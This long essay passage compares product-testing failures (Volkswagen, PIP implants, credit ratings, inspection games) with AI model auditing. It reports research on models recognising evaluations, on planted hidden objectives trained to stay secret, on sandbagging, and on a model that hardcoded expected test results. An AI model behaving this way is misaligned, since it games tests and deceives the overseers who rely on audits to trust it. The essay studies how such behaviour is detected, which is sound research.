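Regulators need a repeatable test to compare one car with another, but repetition also makes the test easy for a car's software to recognize. On-road tests are harder to recognize, though their results are harder to compare because traffic, hills and weather differ from one drive to the next. Regulators can compare cars in the laboratory and use road tests to check that the laboratory results are believable.

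### Products that change after the test

Even an honest test of the right product can go out of date if the maker later changes the product. European rules required implant makers to tell their certifier before changing anything, including raw materials. After the PIP fraud, the French agency inspected other companies in the industry. It sent formal notices to two of the six manufacturers and prepared to act against a third over major changes that the company had not reported to its certifier.

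Regulators can also treat a modified product as a new one. When Volkswagen proposed repairs for its diesel cars, EPA and its California counterpart reviewed the repair for each model separately. They approved most of the proposals on EPA's list but rejected one for some Passats with manual transmissions.

AI models change much faster than implants because developers retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. PIP's last design certificate was valid for five years. If a developer updates a model every month and each update has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious defect, the chance of at least one within a year is 46 percent.

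Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review, while automated checks would cover smaller changes. It is hard to decide which changes should require a full audit. Developers may put off small safety repairs if every change requires one. But if small changes are exempt, they can add up to a different product that nobody has reviewed.

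A tester can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and later check that the developer is still running the same weights. But the fingerprint does not cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, and users who reach the model over the internet cannot check it themselves.

### When unannounced inspections deter cheating

Economists analyze deliberate cheating with an inspection game. Suppose a maker can save $1 million a year by using a cheaper material, but pays a $5 million penalty if an inspector visits that year. A visit costs the inspector $30,000, and catching a cheat is worth $300,000 to the inspector.

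Neither side can settle on a predictable choice. If the inspector always visits, the maker stays honest and the visits are wasted. If the inspector stops visiting, the maker cheats. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the rates at which neither side can do better by changing course:

inspection rate = gain from cheating / penalty = 1/5 = 20 percent,

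cheating rate = cost of a visit / reward for a catch = 30/300 = 10 percent.

The formulas have an odd consequence. Doubling the penalty to $10 million halves the inspection rate to 10 percent, but the cheating rate stays at 10 percent. The inspector simply visits less often, because the threat of each visit is now greater. To reduce cheating, a government would have to make visits cheaper or reward inspectors more for catching cheats. (All of this assumes that both sides calculate perfectly, which the paper goes on to question.)

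An inspector who can make a binding promise does much better, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows for a more general version of the game. Suppose the inspector in the example publicly commits to visiting a quarter of all makers each year, chosen by lottery. A maker who cheats then gains $1 million but expects to pay $1.25 million, so cheating is no longer profitable. The visits cost an average of $7,500 per maker, only $1,500 more than before. The promise is hard to keep, because an inspector who never catches anyone looks like a natural target for budget cuts.

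The random timing of inspections matters as much as their number. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a known schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days. The gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city risked breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days.

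A later analysis by EPA's inspector general supports the same conclusion. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports that soot rose by about 4 percent when some daily monitors went down, and by 9 percent at sites that take readings every three days. These figures are weaker evidence of cheating, because whatever shuts down a monitor may also affect the air.

A maker may also learn from past visits when no more are coming. If an inspector can afford two visits a year and makes both by June, the maker can cheat safely until January. *Recursive Inspection Games* shows that even if the inspector makes a binding promise about how it will inspect, the other side stays honest only while inspections remain. Deciding at random each month whether to visit, regardless of earlier visits, avoids this problem but makes the budget less predictable, because the number of visits varies.

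Surprise visits are also useless if the inspector doesn't know what to look for. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for visits that catch a cheat only some of the time. If each visit in the example has a one-in-ten chance of catching a cheat, even a visit every year costs a cheat only $500,000 on average. That is half of what cheating brings in, so it would not deter the maker, and the inspector would do better to improve the search. Inspections of PIP may have failed for this reason.

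When inspections are very few, keeping their targets secret can be a mistake. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, points out that taxpayers who know audits are unlikely may cheat on everything. Suppose a tax return has 100 items, and cheating on an item saves $100 but costs $500 if caught. If the auditor checks 10 items at random, the expected penalty is only $50 per item, so the taxpayer cheats on all 100. Announcing which 10 will be checked keeps those 10 honest. With 25 random checks, the expected penalty rises to $125 per item and the taxpayer reports all 100 honestly, but announcing which 25 will be checked would lead the taxpayer to cheat on the other 75.

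Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) conclude in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that occasional periods of intensive checks can be part of the best policing strategy. Belgian traffic data support some of their predictions. An AI tester with a small budget might likewise announce that it will always test for the few most dangerous behaviors, and accept weaker deterrence of the others.

An inspection announced in advance can still find defects, because some take longer to hide than the notice allows. When the FDA expanded its unannounced inspections of foreign factories in 2025, it said it had already been finding serious deficiencies there more than twice as often as in domestic inspections, even though the foreign firms had advance warning. It would presumably have found more without the warning, but the comparison can't show how many more, because foreign and domestic factories differ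 in other ways.

The game also assumes that the seller decides whether to cheat. Inspections cannot deter anyone from selling a product with a defect that the seller does not know about, and an AI model's test results can mislead even if everyone at the company is honest.

### Leaked questions and favorable conditions

An AI model may do better in tests than in use because the test questions leaked into its training data, because the developer chose favorable test conditions, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. People often confuse these three reasons, but they need different remedies.

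Developers who train models on huge collections of text from the internet are likely to include benchmark questions by accident, a problem known as benchmark contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of new questions of a certain kind, but 30 percent of a benchmark's questions were in its training data and it can reproduce the answers. It will score 72 percent on the benchmark. As with melamine, the score overstates the quality it is meant to measure. A tester can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty, or by keeping some questions secret.

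Contamination can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. A model that has memorized the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will look more capable of harm than it is. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it may have learned to refuse the published examples but still fulfill similar requests.

A developer can choose test conditions that favor its model. It might allow the model extra computing time, or test it with safety filters that some customers will not have. It might also test several versions and report only the best score. If five versions are equally good, with a true score of 70 and a typical random error of 2 points, the best of the five will score about 72.3 on average, even though every result is genuine. Agreeing on the conditions in advance and publishing every run would fix these problems, but using new test questions would not.

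Outsiders can seldom tell whether the product tested is the product sold. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test. Developers who let outside assessors use non-public information can still substantially influence what the assessment covers, when it takes place and what becomes public.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, has a similar effect to Volkswagen's software. But while Volkswagen installed its software to cheat, a model may pick up this ability from ordinary training without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the evaluator Apollo Research that OpenAI's model o3 came to reason about its evaluations during training meant only to improve its abilities.

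Unannounced tests can surprise a developer, but they don't solve this problem because the model still receives the test and may detect that it looks artificial.

### How well AI models recognize tests

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to look for it in a model's written reasoning. In 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, while searching a long text for one out-of-place fact, wrote that someone might have inserted the fact as a joke or to test its attention. Apollo Research later found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs on certain tests for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often correctly identified the exact purpose of such tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5,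 the report that a developer publishes about a new model, states that evaluation awareness measured this way rose from 20 percent to 80 percent during training.

These figures are lower limits, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues note that models that answer without first reasoning in writing mention evaluations less than 1 percent of the time, but their behavior does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of being tested.

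The alternative is to ask models whether a record comes from a test. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each up to five questions per record, such as whether its main purpose was to get something useful done or to evaluate the model. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

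The results use a measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

| Models | AUROC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | between 0.78 and 0.81 |

The newest model from each of the three companies did best. Anthropic's rise may partly reflect model size, since its lowest score came from a model in its small Haiku line. In 2025 Needham and colleagues had tested nine models on 1,000 other records and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks in which a model acts as an agent. The two sets of records differ too much for the scores to show how fast recognition is improving.

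In this measurement, a model may get some credit for recognizing a style of writing rather than a test. All the models that Li and colleagues compared rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than records written by other models. Which model wrote a record accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores, although it should have made no difference. The real-use records also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's private traffic.

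How often a model identifies a test also depends on the question it is asked. On two benchmarks built around realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motive behind the task, but did so at least 89 percent of the time when asked where the task came from. It could apparently recognize that the material came from a benchmark and still classify the task as practical work. It is unclear which of the two judgments would affect its behavior.

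### How much recognition weakens a test

If a model recognizes every test but behaves the same anyway, its test results are still valid. The best evidence that recognition matters comes from experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and the models' safety-related behavior changed. Li and colleagues cite two such studies from 2025, along with Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, though altering a model's internal activity may have side effects. They also don't show how often recognition changes behavior in an ordinary test.

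A model may behave well because the situation looks like a test, which leads to a false pass. It may also behave badly because the situation looks like a simulation in which nobody can get hurt, which leads to a recorded failure that might not happen in use.

Researchers disagree about how much weight the recognition scores deserve. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often models spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. On that view, a score of 0.89 may greatly overstate how often a model thinks about being tested during normal work. But the upper limit holds only if models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Li and colleagues conclude that results from an easily recognized benchmark are only conditionally valid, and they want developers to publish recognition scores next to safety results. They acknowledge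 that researchers have yet to establish whether models act on what they recognize when nobody asks.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 request in 100 when it does not recognize a test. If it recognizes none of the tests, the sampling formula gives 300 tests a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem. If it recognizes 80 percent of them and answers those safely, the chance falls to 45 percent, and the tester needs 1,500 tests to get back to 95 percent. More tests can therefore make up for partial recognition, provided that the model misses tests more or less at random. If it always recognizes the tests for a particular danger, extra tests of the same kind will not help.

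A model's recognition of a test also affects some results more than others. Recognizing a test does not by itself enable a model to solve a hard problem, so a demonstration of a dangerous ability usually remains good evidence, though Li and colleagues mention exceptions in which models used that recognition to cheat. A failure to show the ability is less reliable, because the model may have held back. The least reliable result is a clean record on an easily recognized test of how the model chooses to behave.

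More realistic tests would help. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. These conversations are closer to real use than invented ones, but they still differ from the tested model's own conversations with users. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the remaining text still carried detectable traces of the model that wrote it.

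Comparing a model's behavior in tests with its behavior on similar requests from real users is the closest equivalent to driving the diesel cars on the road. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the tests, even if no one could yet explain it. The comparison requires access to users' conversations, which developers have but outside testers mostly lack.

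## Inspecting the inside and the production process

A tester who cannot learn enough from a product's behavior can open it up or examine how its maker produced it. Drug regulators have relied on checks of production for decades. Researchers have begun to measure how much such inspections find in AI models, by planting a defect in a model and asking auditors to look for it without telling them what it is.

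### Why drug inspectors audit production

Because the sterility test usually misses low levels of contamination, drug makers try to control every step at which contamination could get in or survive, and they keep records for inspectors. The rules for this are called good manufacturing practice. Inspectors check cleaning logs, instrument calibration, staff training, and how the company responded when a batch went wrong. Since 1962, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if no one can find a defect in the drug itself.

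In heat sterilization, an inspector can learn more from a production record than from a test. Suppose that every vial starts with 100 spores and that each minute of steam at 121°C kills 90 percent of them, which is roughly realistic for a hardy species. After two minutes, a vial holds one living spore on average. After eight minutes, the average is one spore per million vials, a common target in the industry. To confirm that figure with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, the maker would have to test three million vials and find none contaminated. An auditor who trusts the kill rate needs only the temperature chart, which covers every vial in the load.

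The chart can also be wrong. If the thermometer reads three degrees too high, the chart shows eight minutes at 121°C when the vials were really at 118°C, where spores die about half as fast. About one vial in 100 then contains a living spore. An auditor who reads the records could correctly conclude that the company had controls and followed them, but not that the vials were sterile.

Makers can catch this kind of error by placing strips that carry a known number of heat-resistant spores, about a million, in the parts of the load that heat up most slowly. They run the cycle and then try to grow any survivors. In the example, a correct cycle leaves a 1 percent chance that even one spore on a strip survives. With the faulty thermometer, about 100 survive on each strip, and their growth reveals the error.

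Process audits also depend on honest records. PIP passed eight audits of its quality system while it was filling most of its breast implants with the wrong gel.

An AI developer can open its process to the same sort of audit. The auditor could check whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised, kept track of its training data, and got the right person's approval before release. But AI training has no equivalent of the kill rate, so nobody can calculate from the records how the model will behave. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), point out that researchers can train a model to show specific behaviors but cannot control how the training affects its objectives. In their experiment, they rewarded a model for 47 strange habits, and it also picked up five others that its training texts described but nobody had rewarded. A well-run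 training process is therefore much weaker evidence about an AI model than a well-run sterilizer is about a vial.

### Three kinds of access to an AI model

What an AI auditor can infer depends on what the developer lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can infer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Supply inputs and observe outputs | How the model behaves on the inputs tried | Why it behaves that way, and what it does on other inputs |
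| White-box | Also examine the weights and the activations (the numbers the model computes while it handles a text) | Which internal activity goes with a behavior, and whether changing the activity changes the behavior | Whether the auditor has interpreted the activity correctly |
| Training-record | Read the training data and the records of how the developer used it | What the developer taught and rewarded, and which explanations to rule out | What the model learned from it |

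An auditor might notice that a model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe. With black-box access, the auditor can ask for more recipes to see how often this happens. With the training data, the auditor can look for savory recipes that contain chocolate. If there are none, the model is not simply copying one. With white-box access, the auditor can look at which concepts are active while the model writes the recipe, then suppress one to see whether the chocolate disappears.

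Black-box testing also has a theoretical limit, since a model can contain a defect that no efficient black-box test can find.

### Four teams and one planted objective

An auditing game is an experiment in which one team plants a defect in an AI model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues planted a defect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked.

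Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second AI model that imitates human judges by scoring the first one's answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They trained Haiku on AI-written documents that reported these errors as fact, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The resulting model tended to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models. It even exploited some new errors described only in a news article in the prompt.

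Four teams then investigated the model. They began with an open-ended search for worrying behavior. Next, they had to explain why the model ended poems with lines about the poem itself, and list other behaviors with the same cause. An answer counted as correct if it said that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and listed more than 90 percent of those errors.

Three of the teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample held 4.5 million sequences of text, of which about 450 came from the invented documents. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

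| Team | Access | Found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | No | More than 70 |

(The hours for the successful teams run until they discovered that the model had learned about the invented errors. After that, completing the list was easy.)

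A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a recognizable concept. An auditor finds out what a feature stands for by looking at the training texts on which it is most active. The researcher on team 1 fed the model a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors and went through almost 200 of the most active features, one of which led to the documents about reward models. But 1.5 hours is not a typical time. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organizers split after this researcher found the answer before most of the others had woken up.

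Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. When the answer began as a private note about what not to mention, some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study (also invented). The team planned to search the training data for those words, but found the documents slightly sooner by searching for a character's name that recurred in the AI-written texts.

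The most informative comparison is between teams 3 and 4. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so the main difference between the two teams' resources was the training data. Reading the data at random would have worked poorly, because a sample of 1,000 sequences would have had only a 9.5 percent chance of including one of the documents. The data became useful once auditors could use the model's own outputs to decide what to search for.

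Marks and colleagues believe that team 4 could have succeeded, because the model would describe the errors in detail when asked about the Oxford study. But without the data, the team could not rule out simpler explanations, such as the developer having trained the model to show each odd behavior directly. The team identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors. The experiment had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so it cannot show how much each kind of access helps in general.

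### Did the internal tools help?

Team 1's 90-minute success did not prove that the tool had read anything hidden in the model, though it first looked like a victory for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, reports that the researchers were astonished at first. They then tried an ordinary search by meaning, which ranks training texts by how similar they are to a query and doesn't use the model at all. When they searched with the sentence team 1 had used, one of the invented documents came up 20th.

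Further checks gave more favorable results for the tool. Searching the data with an inappropriately chocolatey recipe as the query returns only more recipes. But the features that are active while the model writes such a recipe include some about reward-model errors. By turning these features up and down, the researchers also showed that the features helped cause the chocolate to appear. So the tool adds most when an auditor has noticed an odd behavior but doesn't know what to search for. Anthropic leaves open whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

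Some black-box methods also did well in these later checks, in which the researchers already knew the answer. Prefilling led the model to mention reward models or training on human feedback in 11 percent of its answers, although the researchers had trained it to resist this. Asking it to continue a plain text about an AI assistant, outside the usual chat format, revealed crucial information 11.4 percent of the time. Adding random noise to the activations, which requires white-box access, revealed crucial information less than 1 percent of the time.

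### Models that hide their abilities

A model can also hide its abilities by performing worse in tests than it could, which is called sandbagging. A test for dangerous abilities will then produce a false pass. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a game with five models, some of which underperformed on certain evaluations while others were harmless decoys. The auditors tried ten methods of telling them apart.

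Black-box methods had very little success. The auditors could not reliably separate the two groups by reading the records of the models' work or by prompting the models to admit to sandbagging. They also tried probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception or sandbagging. The probes worked fairly well until the other team gave the models distracting habits that set off false alarms, and the auditors then stopped trusting the probes.

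The most dependable method was to train the models a little further. Training on a single worked example from the evaluation restored full performance in every case. However, the same training also improved models that had not been deliberately underperforming, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the auditor needs to know. An auditor deciding how strong a model's safeguards should be may only need to know its true ability, which the extra training reveals. One deciding whether to trust the model also needs to know whether it was holding back, since a model that deceives in one way may deceive in others. The method also requires correct answers to train on, which are hard to supply for open-ended work, and permission to train the model, which outside testers don't always get.

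### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 kinds of behavior, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training the model on documents that described it or on sample conversations that showed it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

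The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
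| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | about 35% |
| Reports from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The best tools were therefore black-box ones, which appears to conflict with the other two games, but the auditors in those games had different things to find. Many of AuditBench's planted behaviors show up easily in a model's outputs once the auditor finds the right situation. The sandbagging models gave few outward signs, and the fourth team in Anthropic's game had to find a behavior and also explain its cause.

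One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training had contained many of them. Following this clue, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

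White-box tools helped with some models. With a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16, although two of the black-box tools with a helper reached 15. Across the models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with white-box tools than with conversation alone.

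### Why good tools helped the agent less

Sheshadri and colleagues could check whether a tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior before giving the tool to the agent. Some tools passed this check but still did not help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the reason is that the agent made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. When it could prefill the answer, it often started with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solved this by trying many prompts at once.

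Other tools distracted the agent. When it had Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often and used many of its questions to follow up suspicions from the reports. In 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, it discovered that a model always deferred to users, but its successes with a model that withheld information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. Adjusting activations to encourage honesty made the models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

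The check was also easier than the agent's task, because seeing that a clue fits a known answer is easier than thinking of the answer. One of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which is a strong hint for anyone who already knows about the cheating. But the agent only asked more general questions about puzzles and code.

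The result comes from one fairly small auditor model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less of this support. Still, a developer's report on how well its tools work on their own does not show how well its auditors work with them.

### From planted defects to natural ones

Engineers have used planted defects to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a company hides 20 bugs in a program, and its reviewers find 15 of them and 6 real ones. The reviewers seem to catch three quarters of all bugs, so the program probably had about 8 real ones and still has about 2. This method works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones.

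AuditBench gives some idea of how much this assumption matters. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The models in both groups had the same 14 behaviors and differed only in how the researchers trained them. Auditors who find five natural defects in a model should expect to have missed about five more if natural defects are as easy to find as those in the easiest group, and about 18 more if they are as hard to find as those in the hardest.

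Natural defects are probably harder to find than planted ones. In Anthropic's game, the training data described the planted objective explicitly, whereas a natural objective may emerge from many sources that never state it. Other researchers have found that narrow training of the kind used in AuditBench tends to change a small, readable part of a model. Auditors in a game also have reason to believe there is a defect to find.

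But planted defects may also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. Marks and Sheshadri and their colleagues deliberately trained their models to keep secrets, which ordinary training may not do. The AI Security Institute says that a model that was really trying to deceive its testers would probably need to reason about when and how to hold back, which could make it easier to detect than the models in the institute's game. So planted defects may make an audit look better or worse than it is, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

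An auditing game is therefore more useful for exposing a weak audit than for certifying a strong one. Missing a planted defect shows that auditors can miss defects hidden that well, while finding it shows only that they can find that type of defect, planted in that way. Success is more convincing when the game includes many types of defect and several ways of planting them. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this variety because nobody knows which of their models best resemble future ones.

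A buyer also needs to know how often the agent would flag a sound model, which AuditBench cannot show because every model in it had a planted behavior. If the agent wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound models, a clean audit would multiply the odds of a hidden behavior by 0.82 at the hardest group's detection rate. That is about as informative as a passed sterility test is about a batch with 1 percent contamination. At the best tool's 58 percent success rate, the multiplier would be 0.44. The true false-alarm rate could be much higher, because the agent always made ten guesses. The sandbagging game did include harmless models, and false alarms were one of its main difficulties.

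### Reading a model's activity in words

Evidence from audits of real products is scarcer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. The tool consists of two copies of the model, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the activation's information.

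In the audit, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being evaluated but had not said so. Nobody had planted this behavior, and the researchers supported the findings with independent methods. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases. But the researchers could not estimate how likely the tool is to detect a problem, because nobody knows how many others it missed.

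On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those using other methods, and they could succeed even without the training data. The data that mattered so much in the 2025 game may therefore become less necessary as white-box tools improve. However, the tool's training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and does not directly reward true or readable ones. The researchers found that the descriptions still grew more informative during training, but an auditor can't assume that any given description is accurate.

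Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of AI models completely, now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, described in the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, but that white-box methods of monitoring models still need to be improved and evaluated.

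The same update explains why the team thinks the work is urgent. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, black-box auditors will have less to read, and white-box auditors will have to rely more on tools that can still be wrong. White-box auditors should therefore confirm the tools' findings by other means and treat a search that finds nothing as weak evidence that the model is sound.

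## Whether the tester reports what it finds

A tester who finds a defect may have a financial reason not to report it. In most auditing markets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every third-party audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly.

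The usual reply is that a tester that sells false passes will lose its reputation and ruin its own business, because a certificate is worth nothing once buyers stop believing it. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have often defended themselves this way. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) quotes the chief executive of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, as saying "we are in a business where reputational capital is more important."

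### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, work out when this reply is right. In their model, a rater privately receives evidence that an investment is good or bad, then offers a rating to the issuer, the firm selling the investment. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, as was typical in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. A bad rating would put investors off, so the issuer turns it down and the rater earns nothing.

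A rater with bad evidence can therefore tell the truth for free or call the investment good and collect the fee. The risk of lying is that the investment may default, after which investors will ignore the rater's future reports. The rater stays honest as long as

fee < e × p × ρ,

where e is the chance that its evidence is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the future profit it would lose.

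The most a rater can charge for a false rating rises in proportion to the share of investors who trust its ratings. These investors take a rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money, or because regulations let them buy anything with a high enough grade. Sophisticated investors understand the rater's incentives and ignore the rating. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a good rating would be worth $3 million to an ordinary issuer if every investor trusted it, the rater's evidence is right 90 percent of the time, and $10 million of future profit is at stake.

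| Situation | Trusting investors | Chance that a bad investment defaults | Highest fee for lying | Expected loss from lying | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 20% | 10% | $0.6 million | $0.9 million | Honest |
| Boom | 40% | 5% | $1.2 million | $0.45 million | Lies |
| Client three times as large | 20% | 10% | $1.8 million | $0.9 million | Lies |
| Defects that seldom come to light | 20% | 1% | $0.6 million | $0.09 million | Lies |

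The mortgage market before the crisis had both a boom and large clients. Bolton and colleagues cite research showing that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers brought in 80 percent of the business, so a rating agency could lose a lot by offending one of them.

The last row matters most for product testing. A tester's reputation is least reliable for the same defects as a seller's, and those are the defects buyers most need a tester for.

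In a two-period version of the model, the rater risks losing the profit from its future fees, and it is honest only if its future business is worth more than 1/(e × p) times its current business. That multiple is about 11 if a bad investment has a 10 percent chance of default, and 111 if the chance is 1 percent. The model assumes that after a default investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake. If they recognize only half of the lies, the expected loss from lying is half as large.

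### Who pays for a credit rating

Investors used to pay for credit ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which eliminated the difference and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

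A more favorable explanation is that issuers may tell an agency more when they hire it, and better information could justify a higher rating. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors still paid. Both explanations may be partly true. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found across bonds suggests leniency, but the issuers who paid the highest fees may also have had the most information to share.

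Differences in information are a less convincing explanation when two teams at the same agency disagree. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, securities backed by pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

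Charging investors does not remove the conflict of interest either, because an investor who already owns a bond would rather not see its rating fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence that raters bias their ratings in favour of the positions their paying clients hold, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who might notice the bias.

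### Competing for customers

Competition improves buyers' chances of finding an honest tester, but also sellers' chances of finding a lenient or mistaken one. Like the owners who resubmit trading cards, an issuer can try several raters and publish only the best rating. Bolton and colleagues find that two honest raters therefore create less total value than one, though two honest raters are still better than one that lies. In *Credit Rating and Competition*, Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010) find that competing agencies are also more prone to inflate their ratings than a monopoly is. Competition had the opposite effect in Lizzeri's model, where certifiers could not lie and had no gullible buyers to exploit.

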